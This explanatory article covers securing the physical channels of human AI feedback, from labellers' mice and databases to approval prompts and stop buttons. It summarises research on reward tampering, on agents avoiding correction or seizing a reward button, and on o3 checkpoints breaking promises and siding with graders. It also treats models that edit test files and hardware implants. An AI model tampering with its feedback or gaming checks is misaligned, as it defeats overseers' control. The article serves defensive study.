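# Securing the physical channels through which humans give AI systems feedback

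## What are the physical channels of human feedback?

Human feedback is information people give to guide what an AI system learns or does. People choose the better of two answers, approve or refuse a proposed action, press a stop button, or set up cameras and instruments whose readings count as success or failure. Each signal passes through switches, chips, cables, programs and storage, and something along the way could alter it. The *feedback channel* is everything a human judgement passes through between the person and the software that trains or controls the AI system.

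Much of this feedback is used in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each (the reward) and adjusts itself to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for the score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual solution, which is to use people's judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores the outputs and so supplies the rewards. People no longer have to rate everything the system does, but a single judgement affects the scores of many outputs that no person will ever see.

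### One label, from click to training update

Suppose a labeller, someone whom a company pays to judge outputs, reads a question with two answers, prefers answer B and clicks on it.

Her finger closes a switch in the mouse. A small processor there runs firmware, the device's built-in software, which encodes the button press and the mouse's recent movement as a short numerical report. The USB controller, a chip that manages the computer's USB ports, receives the report. The operating system adds up the movements to work out where the pointer is, then sends the click to the program whose window is under it, in this case a web browser. At this point the signal is only a button press at a position on the screen. The labelling page turns it into a judgement by matching that position to the button it has drawn for answer B.

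The browser then sends a record over the network to a server, which writes it into a database. Some later changes to the record are legitimate. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes labellers rating their preference on five- or eight-point scales, and developers then reducing each rating to a choice between two answers. Data companies deliver the labels in weekly batches, and developers tend to discard more of the early batches for poor quality. Training software fits the reward model to the remaining labels, and a further training run uses the reward model's scores to update the AI system.

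| Step | Who controls it | What a change there would do |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse or keyboard, with its firmware | The manufacturer, then anyone who has handled the device | The computer would receive a different click or keystroke from the one the labeller made |
| USB controller | The makers of the chip and the computer | The same, for every device on its ports |
| Operating system | Its publisher and the machine's administrator | Every program would receive altered input, and the screen could show altered answers |
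| Browser and labelling page | The browser's publisher and the company running the page | A click on B could produce a record for A |
| Network | Network operators | An unencrypted label could arrive changed; an encrypted one could still arrive late or never |
| Database | Administrators at the data company and the AI developer | Thousands of labels could change or disappear long after the labellers had finished |
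| Reward model | The developer's training staff | Outputs would receive wrong scores even if every label were right |
| Training update | The same staff and the operators of the computing cluster | The AI system would learn from something other than the reward model's scores |

The channel also runs from the server to the labeller's eyes. If the page swaps the two answers on her screen but not in its records, the database stores the wrong preference, even though she clicked honestly and all her devices work correctly. Experiments on people could test whether she would notice the swap.

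No single party can see the whole path. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature, follows Katya (a pseudonym), who took a job with Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Mercor's terms required her to install monitoring software on her computer. Nobody told her whose AI she was training; the managers spoke only of "the client". By Mercor's count, about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. An AI developer who buys such work may know very little about the computers where it was done.

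### What one flipped label does

The standard reward model rests on a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. As Lambert sets it out, the reward model gives each answer a score, r_A and r_B, and the scores imply a probability:

P(B preferred to A) = sigmoid(r_B − r_A), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 for answer B gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the labeller made:

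penalty = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Let P be the model's current probability that B beats A. When the label correctly records B, the slope of the penalty is −(1 − P) with respect to r_B and +(1 − P) with respect to r_A. Training moves against the slope, so it raises r_B and lowers r_A, each in proportion to 1 − P. If somebody has flipped the label to A, training moves both scores the wrong way, raising r_A and lowering r_B in proportion to P.

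The flipped label also pushes the scores harder than the correct label would when the model already favors the right answer. If B's score is ahead by 1, the correct label pushes with a force of 0.27 and the flipped one with 0.73, because the penalty is larger when the model gave the label a lower probability. Since one neural network produces both scores, the push also changes the scores of similar answers.

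Large datasets dilute random errors. If 80% of labels on some type of question favour B, the fitted lead of B is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Flipping a tenth of the labels at random lowers the share favouring B to 74% and the lead to about 1.05, so the preference is weaker but still in the right direction. However, flipping every label on one narrow topic changes the lead on that topic to −1.39, and may barely change the error rate of the whole dataset. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which deals with the related problem of mistakes by automatic checkers, reports that language-model training is robust to erroneous rewards. This finding is less reassuring about someone who picks which labels to change than about sticking keys and tired labellers.

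### Approvals, stop buttons and sensors

Other channels carry fewer signals, and each signal matters more. Many AI agents (systems that take actions such as editing files or sending messages) pause before a risky step and ask a person to allow or refuse it. A single false "allow" lets the action go ahead, because it isn't averaged with other responses. The on-screen description of the action is also part of the channel. If the agent wrote it, the agent has shaped what the person thinks she is approving.

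A lost stop signal looks the same at the receiving end as nobody having pressed the stop button. Engineers of industrial machinery deal with this by reversing the signal, so that the machine runs only while it keeps receiving permission and a cut wire halts it. Unlike ordinary machinery, an AI agent may also have an incentive to prevent people from turning it off, which Leike and colleagues list among the known problems of agent design.

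With cameras and instruments, people make the judgement in advance. An engineer might decide that a robot succeeds if the camera shows a cup on the shelf. After that, software computes the reward from the camera's readings with no person involved. A change in the scene, at the lens, in the cable or in the software that interprets the image can therefore change the reward.

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulated world around this possibility. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward the agent observes always matches the true one, which they call the secure feedback assumption. In REALab the reward is represented physically within the simulated world, for example by the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. The agent receives c(S, K, D) in place of the true feedback D, where S is the state of the world, K is the question the agent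 asked, and c is a "corruption function". The channel is secure if c returns D unchanged. Each row of the table above is a place where c might return something else.

### What a secure channel would have to guarantee

"Secure" covers several properties, and a channel can have some without the others.

- *Integrity* means that a signal arrives as its sender sent it. The labeller chose B, and the training software reads B.
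- *Confidentiality* means that nobody else reads the signal. A competitor cannot learn which answers a developer's labellers prefer.
- *Authenticity* means that the signal comes from its supposed sender. An approval in a doctor's name came from the doctor and not from a program using her account.
- *Freshness* means that the signal is new and not a replay. Yesterday's approval of one payment does not release a second payment today.

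Someone who copies a database of labels breaches its confidentiality but does not affect its integrity. Encryption protects confidentiality by hiding a message from eavesdroppers, but it does not by itself show who sent the message or when.

The usual tools for integrity and authenticity are hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file of any length. Changing one label in a file of a million produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to construct another file with the same fingerprint. A hash helps only if the checker has kept the original fingerprint somewhere safe, because an intruder who can replace both the file and the fingerprint leaves no mismatch. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature on the data, and anyone with the matching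 public key can check it. To ensure freshness, the receiving system sends a random number it has never used before and accepts only a signature that covers that number.

A signature shows only that the holder of a key signed exactly these data. If altered firmware changes a labeller's B to an A before the computer signs the record, the signature on A is still valid. Cryptography protects a label only once it is signed, and much of the physical channel comes before signing.

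Security engineers therefore identify the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a given claim to hold. If the signature is made in the browser, the trusted computing base for the claim "this labeller chose B" includes the mouse, the USB controller, the operating system, the browser, the page and the screen. Monitoring software of the kind Katya had to install may also belong there if it has enough access to alter what other programs receive. A smaller trusted computing base is easier to examine, but examination can't eliminate it. One program can check another, and firmware can check the first program, but the chain has to start with a component that people simply assume works correctly, called the root of trust. In many computers, a security chip called the trusted platform module fills part of this role.

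### Who might tamper

An *outsider* has no legitimate access and must break in over a network or get at an unattended machine. An *insider*, such as a database administrator or a training engineer, already has access. A dishonest labeller is also an insider, but securing the channel does not stop her from deliberately clicking on the worse answer, because the channel still transmits her click unaltered.

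A *supplier* provides part of the channel, such as a keyboard, a software library or the labels themselves, and may serve several rival developers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that the supplier Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, and that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In March 2026, Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack, which reaches a company through something it depends on, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (虎嗅, 2026) puts the resulting leak at four terabytes. A leak is a failure of confidentiality, but it also matters for integrity because an intruder who can read a supplier's files may be close to being able to change them.

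The remaining possibility is the *AI system* whose behaviour the feedback is meant to shape. It could act through software, for instance if it has access to the machine that displays its own approval prompts. It could also act through people, by deceiving or persuading someone who has access. Researchers call it reward tampering when a system improperly influences the process that produces its reward. In practice, this case differs from the others because developers grant the access themselves. An agent that maintains a company's servers has an administrator's permissions, and one that writes the labelling page in effect has a supplier's access.

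### How much human feedback remains in 2026

Clicks recording which answer a person preferred were once central to post-training. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, people wrote example answers and compared outputs, and a reward model trained on those comparisons supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how published recipes have changed since. From 2024, they added rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was trained mainly through large-scale reinforcement learning on such rewards, and in 2026 several developers began training many specialist models and merging them into one.

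For the many tasks that have no automatic check, the two dominant forms of supervision are preferences and rubrics, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer. In the basic form given by Shan and Shao (2026) in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a judge, often another AI model, scores the answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that goes further than most. Its developers dropped the conventional reward model, which is trained on extensive human labels, and had the system itself judge answers against rubrics, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

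Other developers still pay for human choices. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company engages workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found that recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour for such work in October. 虎嗅 describes demand shifting from simple labels to tasks, practice environments and the checkers that grade them. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the exact mixture of human and AI preferences behind the newest models.

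The channel matters no less when humans supply a smaller share of the feedback. A flipped label affects one comparison among perhaps hundreds of thousands. But a person also types the rubric, and changing a criterion or weight alters the reward of every answer that the judge scores with it. The shift to rubrics does help the defender somewhat, because a person can reread a page of criteria before signing it but can't review a million clicks. It doesn't help protect approval prompts and stop buttons, because their purpose is to put a person's decision ahead of the machine's.

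## Why might an AI system tamper with its own feedback?

Developers who train a system by reinforcement learning hope it will raise its reward by doing the task they had in mind. A system that can influence its feedback channel could instead tamper with the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) works out when an agent has a reason to do this.

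### Intended and observed reward

The analysis separates two quantities that ordinary reinforcement learning treats as one. The intended reward is the number that would encourage the task the designers want done. The observed reward is the number that reaches the agent. If S_t is the state of the world at time t, then

intended reward = R(S_t; Θ*)

observed reward = R(S_t; Θ_t)

where Θ* stands for the settings of the reward function that the designers intend, and Θ_t for the settings of the one actually running at time t. A standard agent maximises the sum of its observed rewards. If its actions can change Θ_t, it can raise that sum without achieving anything the designers care about.

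Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds about, and the designers want diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. Two weights determine what the agent observes:

observed reward = w_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + w_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The intended weights are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts with incorrect weights that reward rocks. One square represents the user, who corrects the weights when the agent passes. Two other squares represent the weights, and stepping on either flips the sign of that weight. The best strategy for a standard agent is to set both weights to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it then observes a reward of 2, while the intended reward is 0.

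An agent that avoids correction by walking around the user is also tampering with its feedback, even if it alters no equipment, because the designers were relying on that correction.

Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering, and they include cases where the agent influences the feedback that trains the reward function. Interfering with a labeller's mouse would be one such case, because her clicks train the reward model.

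Input tampering feeds false information to the reward function without changing the function itself. In another version of the gridworld, the program counts the diamonds that the agent can see in the goal area, and one square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The highest-scoring agent fills its whole view with fakes and then walks to the goal. This blinds the agent too if it shares a camera with the reward function, but not if the reward function has its own. Similarly, the agent doesn't need a labeller's mouse for its own work, so it would lose no information by altering one.

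### The causal condition

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to something else. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event increases its observed reward.

They look for such goals with causal influence diagrams. These have nodes for the agent's decisions, for facts about the world and for rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. Influencing a fact can be an instrumental goal only if the fact lies on a path of arrows running from a decision to a reward. For a labeller's mouse, the path would be

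agent's action → mouse firmware → recorded label → reward model → reward

If none of the agent's actions can affect the firmware, even a very capable agent has no instrumental goal of altering it.

The diagrams can rule out an instrumental goal, but they can never prove that one is present. Even when a path is complete, each arrow means only that one thing *can* depend on another. If the data company throws a labeller's work away, for example, an agent gains nothing by altering her mouse. It also gains nothing by tampering with a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state.

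A diagram can rule out tampering only if it has an arrow for every influence, which is hard to ensure with real machines. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A diagram based on the designers' understanding of the game would have had no arrow from the player's moves to the program's code. A defender who forgets that an agent can reach a firmware updater would likewise leave out an arrow.

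The analysis also assumes that the agent learns while acting in the same world as the software that computes its rewards. But developers often collect human labels in a separate phase, in which people judge stored answers. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over in some form to this kind of training, but they leave the details to later work.

Standard simulators give an agent no way to tamper with its reward, so even perfect behavior in them is no evidence of what the agent would do if it could. Kumar and colleagues built REALab to make such tampering possible. REALab also distinguishes between brief and lasting corruption. It represents the reward as the distance between two blocks, a base block and an offset block. To write a new value, the simulator places the offset block relative to the base block's *original* position. The next write therefore repairs the damage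 if the agent has pushed the offset block, but later readings stay wrong if it has pushed the base block. Changing a label is much like pushing the offset block, and changing firmware is much like pushing the base block.

Kumar and colleagues observe that rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning both train the agent and measure how well it did. REALab separates these two functions and keeps the measurement beyond the agent's reach, so a researcher can compare the rewards the agent observed with what it achieved. Outside a simulation, developers rarely have a true reward to use in this comparison.

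### Would a trained system want reward at all?

The causal condition describes agents that maximise observed reward. Whether training produces such agents is disputed.

The simplest feedback device is a button on a wall that delivers a reward when a person presses it. The press is easy to notice and comes just before every reward. A system that models its surroundings and plans ahead could therefore come to value the press itself, perhaps after only a few rewards, much as an animal can become addicted to a drug after a few doses. Its owner could then get useful work from it by promising to press the button after each finished job.

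This arrangement is a terrible plan for controlling advanced AI because it works only while the system can't seize the button or manipulate the person who presses it. Locks, network security and cryptographic tokens that require several people's consent might delay that, but they don't remove the motive. A system that could get past them would have good reason to take the button and keep people away from it.

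The opposing argument is that trained agents need not seek reward at all. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, credit Turner (2022) with the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. For example, if a robot receives a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later learns that pressing a certain button would strengthen whatever it had just been doing. This gives it no reason to press the button, because pressing would make it care about buttons, which a robot that cares about rubbish has reason to avoid.

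Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about training. The first argument assumes that the button is visible from the start and that the system plans with a model of the world. The second assumes that the system encounters the button only after training has shaped what it pursues, and that the learning method simply reinforces past behaviour. Either could be right about some system. The second argument still leaves some cause for worry, because a robot whose trainer rewards floors that *look* clean may learn to value their appearance.

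The system's goal also affects which part of the channel is at risk. If the goal were to have a particular person press a particular button, the system would have a reason to control that button and that person. If the goal were a high number, it could bypass both and tamper with the software that computes the number.

### Evidence from trained models

In 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that language models can alter files that define a reward function. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that these files were not used in the models' actual training. Later work has tried to measure the motive for tampering more directly.

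Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They took two copies of a model and trained each further on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers did not put this information in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and do what it thought the testers wanted. The documents described these preferences but never showed an AI model acting on them, so that the copies could not simply imitate an example.

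The models had to believe that the grader and another party wanted different things. In preliminary experiments, models were given beliefs only about what one party wanted, and they inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that did what the grader liked might therefore have been trying to please its users.

The researchers next gave each copy a coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using it. They tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model, one from early in a training run and one from late. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.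 The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these are not rates for o3 as OpenAI released it.

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had seen any of the documents. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. The result is therefore better evidence that the model's honesty depended on the grader than that a belief about the grader made an honest model lie. In a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

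Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations and four checkpoints, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Its preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, since that should have strengthened those preferences too.

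The method also picked out models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the files that tested their work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained these models separately. On one style choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

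All the o3 evidence comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find it. That result is hard to interpret because the method is difficult to tune. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable measurements, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the method was badly tuned for it. The increase in o3 looks real, but it is unclear how common the effect is.

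There is a theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking elsewhere. A habit that suits one kind of task earns reward only on that kind, while reward-seeking, the strategy of working out what the grader wants, can earn reward on all of them. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a mathematical toy model, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough diversity makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very improbable, and the diversity required grows roughly as a power of that initial improbability.

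Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It too predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. If so, developers who broaden their training to make models more capable may also strengthen the motive to tamper.

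### Skewing the labels without touching a device

A model can corrupt human feedback through its answers alone. Developers usually build preference datasets from the outputs of the model they are training, and each label records which answer was better but not why. Hahm and colleagues demonstrated a possible consequence, using the word "AI" as a harmless stand-in for unwanted behaviour.

The researchers first trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", it tended to give either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor one that did not. They then sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and had another model, GPT-4.1, rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. In 41.21% of the pairs only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Yet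 between answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 usually preferred the one without the word. People who labelled answers under the same protocol produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%.

The reward model learned to favor mentions of AI as well as quality. Given new pairs of answers with similar content, it scored the one that mentioned AI higher 76.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning against those scores then raised the share of the model's answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to 100%. The researchers also tested nine more worrying tendencies, including sexism, the promotion of particular brands and self-preservation. They did not run full reinforcement learning on these, but all nine became more common when the reward model picked the best of several answers.

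The effect depends on the link between the quirk and answer quality. When Hahm and colleagues made the two types of answer equally good, the quirk did not spread. When quality differed only slightly, selecting the best of 16 answers tripled the quirk's frequency, from 11.0% to 33.2%. In another test, they mixed skewed pairs into an ordinary dataset, and a 5% share produced amplification comparable to the original.

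Defences did not work well. With two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features, the quirk appeared in at most 59% and 67% of answers respectively during reinforcement learning, but the answers also improved much less. Independent reward models that were not biased towards the word still gave higher scores to answers containing it, because those answers were better.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quirk and quality, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. Their model did not need to be aware that it was in training or to seek reward, so the experiment is not evidence of a motive. It does show a limit of secure hardware, because a model could still learn the wrong thing from a dataset in which every label arrived exactly as the labeller sent it, with a valid signature.

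### Motive and ability

The experiments on reward-seeking mostly concern motive. Evidence of ability comes from cases that Højmark and colleagues collected from several developers, in which models searched for grading scripts, exploited weaknesses in tests or otherwise got around the checks on their work. These cases involve software and files, and none of the studies above reports an AI system altering a device through which a person gave feedback, such as a keyboard or mouse, or the device's firmware.

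If an AI system tried to change human judgements, the labelling page or the database would usually be an easier target than the labeller's mouse. Input devices would become more attractive targets as defenders secured the software, and they already matter more for approvals and stop buttons than for labelling. An agent with administrator rights on the computer where a person approves its actions has a way to influence those approvals, even if the system's causal diagram doesn't show it.

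Isolating or encrypting the reward process is meant to limit an agent's ability to tamper with its feedback. Everitt and colleagues do not expect these defences to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. They prefer training designs that remove the agent's incentive to tamper. Such designs would not stop tampering by a dishonest supplier or database administrator, whose motives do not depend on how the system learns.

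## What do known hardware implants show about inspecting a keyboard?

A hardware implant is a component that makes a device do something its owner doesn't know about. In the best-documented case of keyboard tampering, the Soviet Union got implants into 16 electric typewriters (IBM Selectrics) at the US embassy in Moscow and the US consulate in Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how the agency found them in an operation called GUNMAN.

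### The search of the Moscow embassy

The search began after the NSA learned in August 1983 that another country had discovered an implant in equipment at its own embassy. Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug*, citing a later Russian news article, identifies the country as France and the equipment as a teleprinter, a machine that sends typed text over a wire. NSA analysts examined the implant and concluded that making its parts had required a large, modern industry, so there were probably more implants. They also judged that only the best-trained technicians would normally find one by taking equipment apart and looking at it.

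The NSA therefore decided to bring the embassy's electronic equipment to the United States for examination, and President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984. The agency first had to find replacements, but the embassy had no central inventory, and its blueprints often did not match the machines that suppliers had delivered. The agency found replacements for nearly everything except the typewriters. The embassy needed 250, but the agency could get only 50, so it replaced the ones in the most sensitive offices.

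NSA staff X-rayed each new item before shipment, took it apart and recorded its peculiarities, so that inspectors could check it against these records when it came back from the field. They then coated some components with a material that would reveal tampering and sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviet Union could not replicate. The staples in the burlap around the crates had microscopic markings. Light sensors in the trailers recorded the date whenever anyone opened the doors. Couriers travelled with the equipment, US personnel guarded it in a German warehouse, and alarms in the embassy attic alerted the Marine guards. As far as the NSA knows, nobody interfered with any of it.

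The Soviets shut off power to the embassy's elevator after the first day of deliveries, so staff carried most of the equipment by hand, about 10 tons in and 11 tons out. At NSA headquarters, a team of about 25 inspected each item by eye, X-rayed it and compared the image with known standards. The team examined the cryptographic machines first, and many members expected to find the implant there.

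On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw unexpected circuits near the keyboard. The next morning his colleagues argued about whether he had found an implant, because some typewriters had a memory that could explain additional circuits. The location of the circuits, inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine, persuaded them that he had. The technician said he was lucky, because after so many days of looking at X-rays he could easily have missed it.

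Six of the 44 typewriters returned from Moscow contained implants. The NSA then taught inspectors from other agencies what to look for, and they found seven more in the Moscow embassy and three in Leningrad. Finding the first implant had taken months and more X-ray film than Polaroid produced in three years. The later ones were easier to find because inspectors had an example to compare them with.

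### Copying and changing

A Selectric prints with a small ball that turns and tilts to bring each character into position. The implants sensed the movement of the parts that controlled the ball and radioed the result to a listening post. They could not detect spaces or backspaces, which did not turn or tilt the ball, so the Soviets had to guess some of the text.

The GUNMAN implants copied what people typed without changing it. They breached confidentiality, but they are not evidence that anyone has altered what people enter on a keyboard. They do show that a hidden device can go undetected for years inside a machine that people use every day, even in a building whose occupants expect spies.

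An implant that copies keystrokes has to send the copy out, which gives defenders a signal to look for. The embassy's inspectors missed the signals because their equipment dated from the 1950s and the implants sent very short bursts close to the frequencies of television stations. A radio sweep would not find an implant that changed a labeller's B into an A, because that implant would not need to send anything out of the room. However, it would leave wrong labels in the database, where an audit might catch them.

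### Why the 1978 inspection failed

US inspectors had come close to finding the implants six years earlier, in 1978, when they discovered an antenna in the embassy's chimney but never worked out what it was for. A technician also examined typewriters that year, but he X-rayed only the motor, its starting capacitor and the switch because he assumed that any implant would draw on the machine's power supply. Maneki explains that the implants of the time ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged.

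Her own shipping dates complicate the explanation. Four of the altered typewriters had gone to Moscow by the start of 1978. Three ran on batteries, but the fourth, shipped in November 1977, drew its power from the mains. Perhaps the technician never examined that machine, or perhaps its switch looked normal, since only some of the implants came with a modified one. In 1984 a modified switch revealed the first implant, so the technician's assumption in 1978 was reasonable, but only for some versions of the device.

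The dates also show how quickly an inspection can become outdated. Nine of the 13 altered typewriters in Moscow arrived in February 1982 or January 1984, so even a perfect inspection in 1978 would have found at most four. Four more arrived only weeks before Reagan approved the search. A clean result is reliable only while someone controls the machine afterwards, which is why the NSA was so careful with bags and staples.

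Missing records made the damage hard to assess. The FBI tried to establish when the altered typewriters had arrived, where they had been placed and who had used them, but the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years. An AI developer could avoid this problem by keeping a log of which device each label came through. If one keyboard turned out to contain an implant, the developer could discard the labels from that keyboard and keep the rest.

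### How many machines to open

The 44 typewriters make a convenient example of what sampling can achieve. Suppose an inspector picks n of them at random and never misses an implant in a machine he opens. Six machines contain implants and 38 do not, so the probability that he finds nothing is

P(miss all six) = C(38, n) / C(44, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For five machines this is

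(38 × 37 × 36 × 35 × 34) / (44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40) ≈ 0.46

| Machines opened | Chance of finding nothing if 6 of the 44 have implants | Chance of finding nothing if 1 of the 44 has an implant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 89% |
| 10 | 19% | 77% |
| 17 | 4% | 61% |
| 20 | 2% | 55% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered machine, the inspector would have to open 42 of the 44.

These figures assume perfect inspection. An inspector who X-rays only the power parts will miss every battery-powered implant, even if he examines all 44 machines repeatedly. He would do better to examine fewer machines with two methods that rest on different assumptions.

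An inspector might also do better to start with the keyboards used for the most sensitive work than to choose at random. The 44 typewriters the NSA examined came from the most sensitive offices, and 14% of them had implants. If the embassy had 250 typewriters in all, about 3% of the others had implants, and a random sample of five from the whole building would have missed all 13 implants 76% of the time. The Soviets had an obvious reason to prefer the typewriters that produced secrets, and inspectors could have used the same reasoning to decide which ones to check.

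A company with tens of thousands of labellers can detect widespread tampering by inspecting a random sample of their keyboards. If someone had altered 5% of the keyboards, a sample of 59 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But sampling offers almost no protection to the one person whose keypress approves an AI agent's riskiest actions. An attacker interested in those approvals would alter only that person's keyboard, so the defender has to inspect it.

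### Interception in the post

The Soviets probably installed the implants while their customs officials held the typewriters before delivery. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour per machine.

The NSA has used the same opportunity. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* draws on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, including an internal NSA article from June 2010. The article described how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, took them to a secret location, installed implants that would later connect to the agency, then repacked the equipment and sent it on to the customer. Months after one such shipment reached Syria's state telephone company, an implant connected to the NSA and gave it access to the country's mobile network as well as the internet equipment the agency had targeted. The Intercept has also published a 2012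 classification guide for an NSA programme whose work included "supply chain-enabling" and "hardware implant-enabling", with staff in China, South Korea and Germany.

These documents concern network equipment, and none of the operations they describe changed a person's keystrokes. But they show that buying from an honest manufacturer is not enough, because someone can intercept the parcel on its way to the buyer. The interceptor has to know which parcel is going to the target, so a developer can avoid this by sending someone, unannounced, to buy a keyboard from a shop. This costs almost nothing, but it does not help if the factory has altered every keyboard of that model.

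It is hard to say how common such tampering is. In a secret 2009 report, US intelligence agencies acknowledged they had limited information about attacks on supply chains, largely because they lacked the access and technology to detect them reliably. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that tampering is rare.

### Payment terminals

A payment terminal resembles an approval prompt because the bank treats a customer's keypresses as her consent. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two terminals widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both had passed Visa's security evaluation. A terminal could pass by meeting any of several conditions, such as having tamper detection that would cost more than $25,000 per device to defeat.

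Neither terminal met any of the conditions, as the researchers explain in a later article, *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009). They had bought each one online for less than $20 and could record card details and PINs from both with cheap materials, without setting off the tamper detection. The terminals' lid switches and sensor meshes protected the banks' secret keys fairly well but did much less to protect the customer's PIN. A buyer who read that such a device was "tamper-resistant" would need to ask which of its contents the sensors protected.

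The certificates had misled people partly because manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories that evaluated their products, which rewarded lenient laboratories. The British banks' trade association, APACS, had approved the Ingenico terminal on the basis of a secret report and would not name the laboratory. APACS described the terminal as "evaluated" under Common Criteria, an international scheme for checking the security of products, but no official body had certified it. After the research came out, the scheme renamed the "List of Evaluated Products" on its website to "Certified Product List".

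APACS declined to withdraw the terminals, arguing that the attack was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler ways to commit fraud. But criminals were tampering with terminals, and in one case a court convicted a defendant of £2 million of fraud by this method. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, a summary by the same team, says that shop staff might notice an altered terminal if they were trained to, but that they received no such training.

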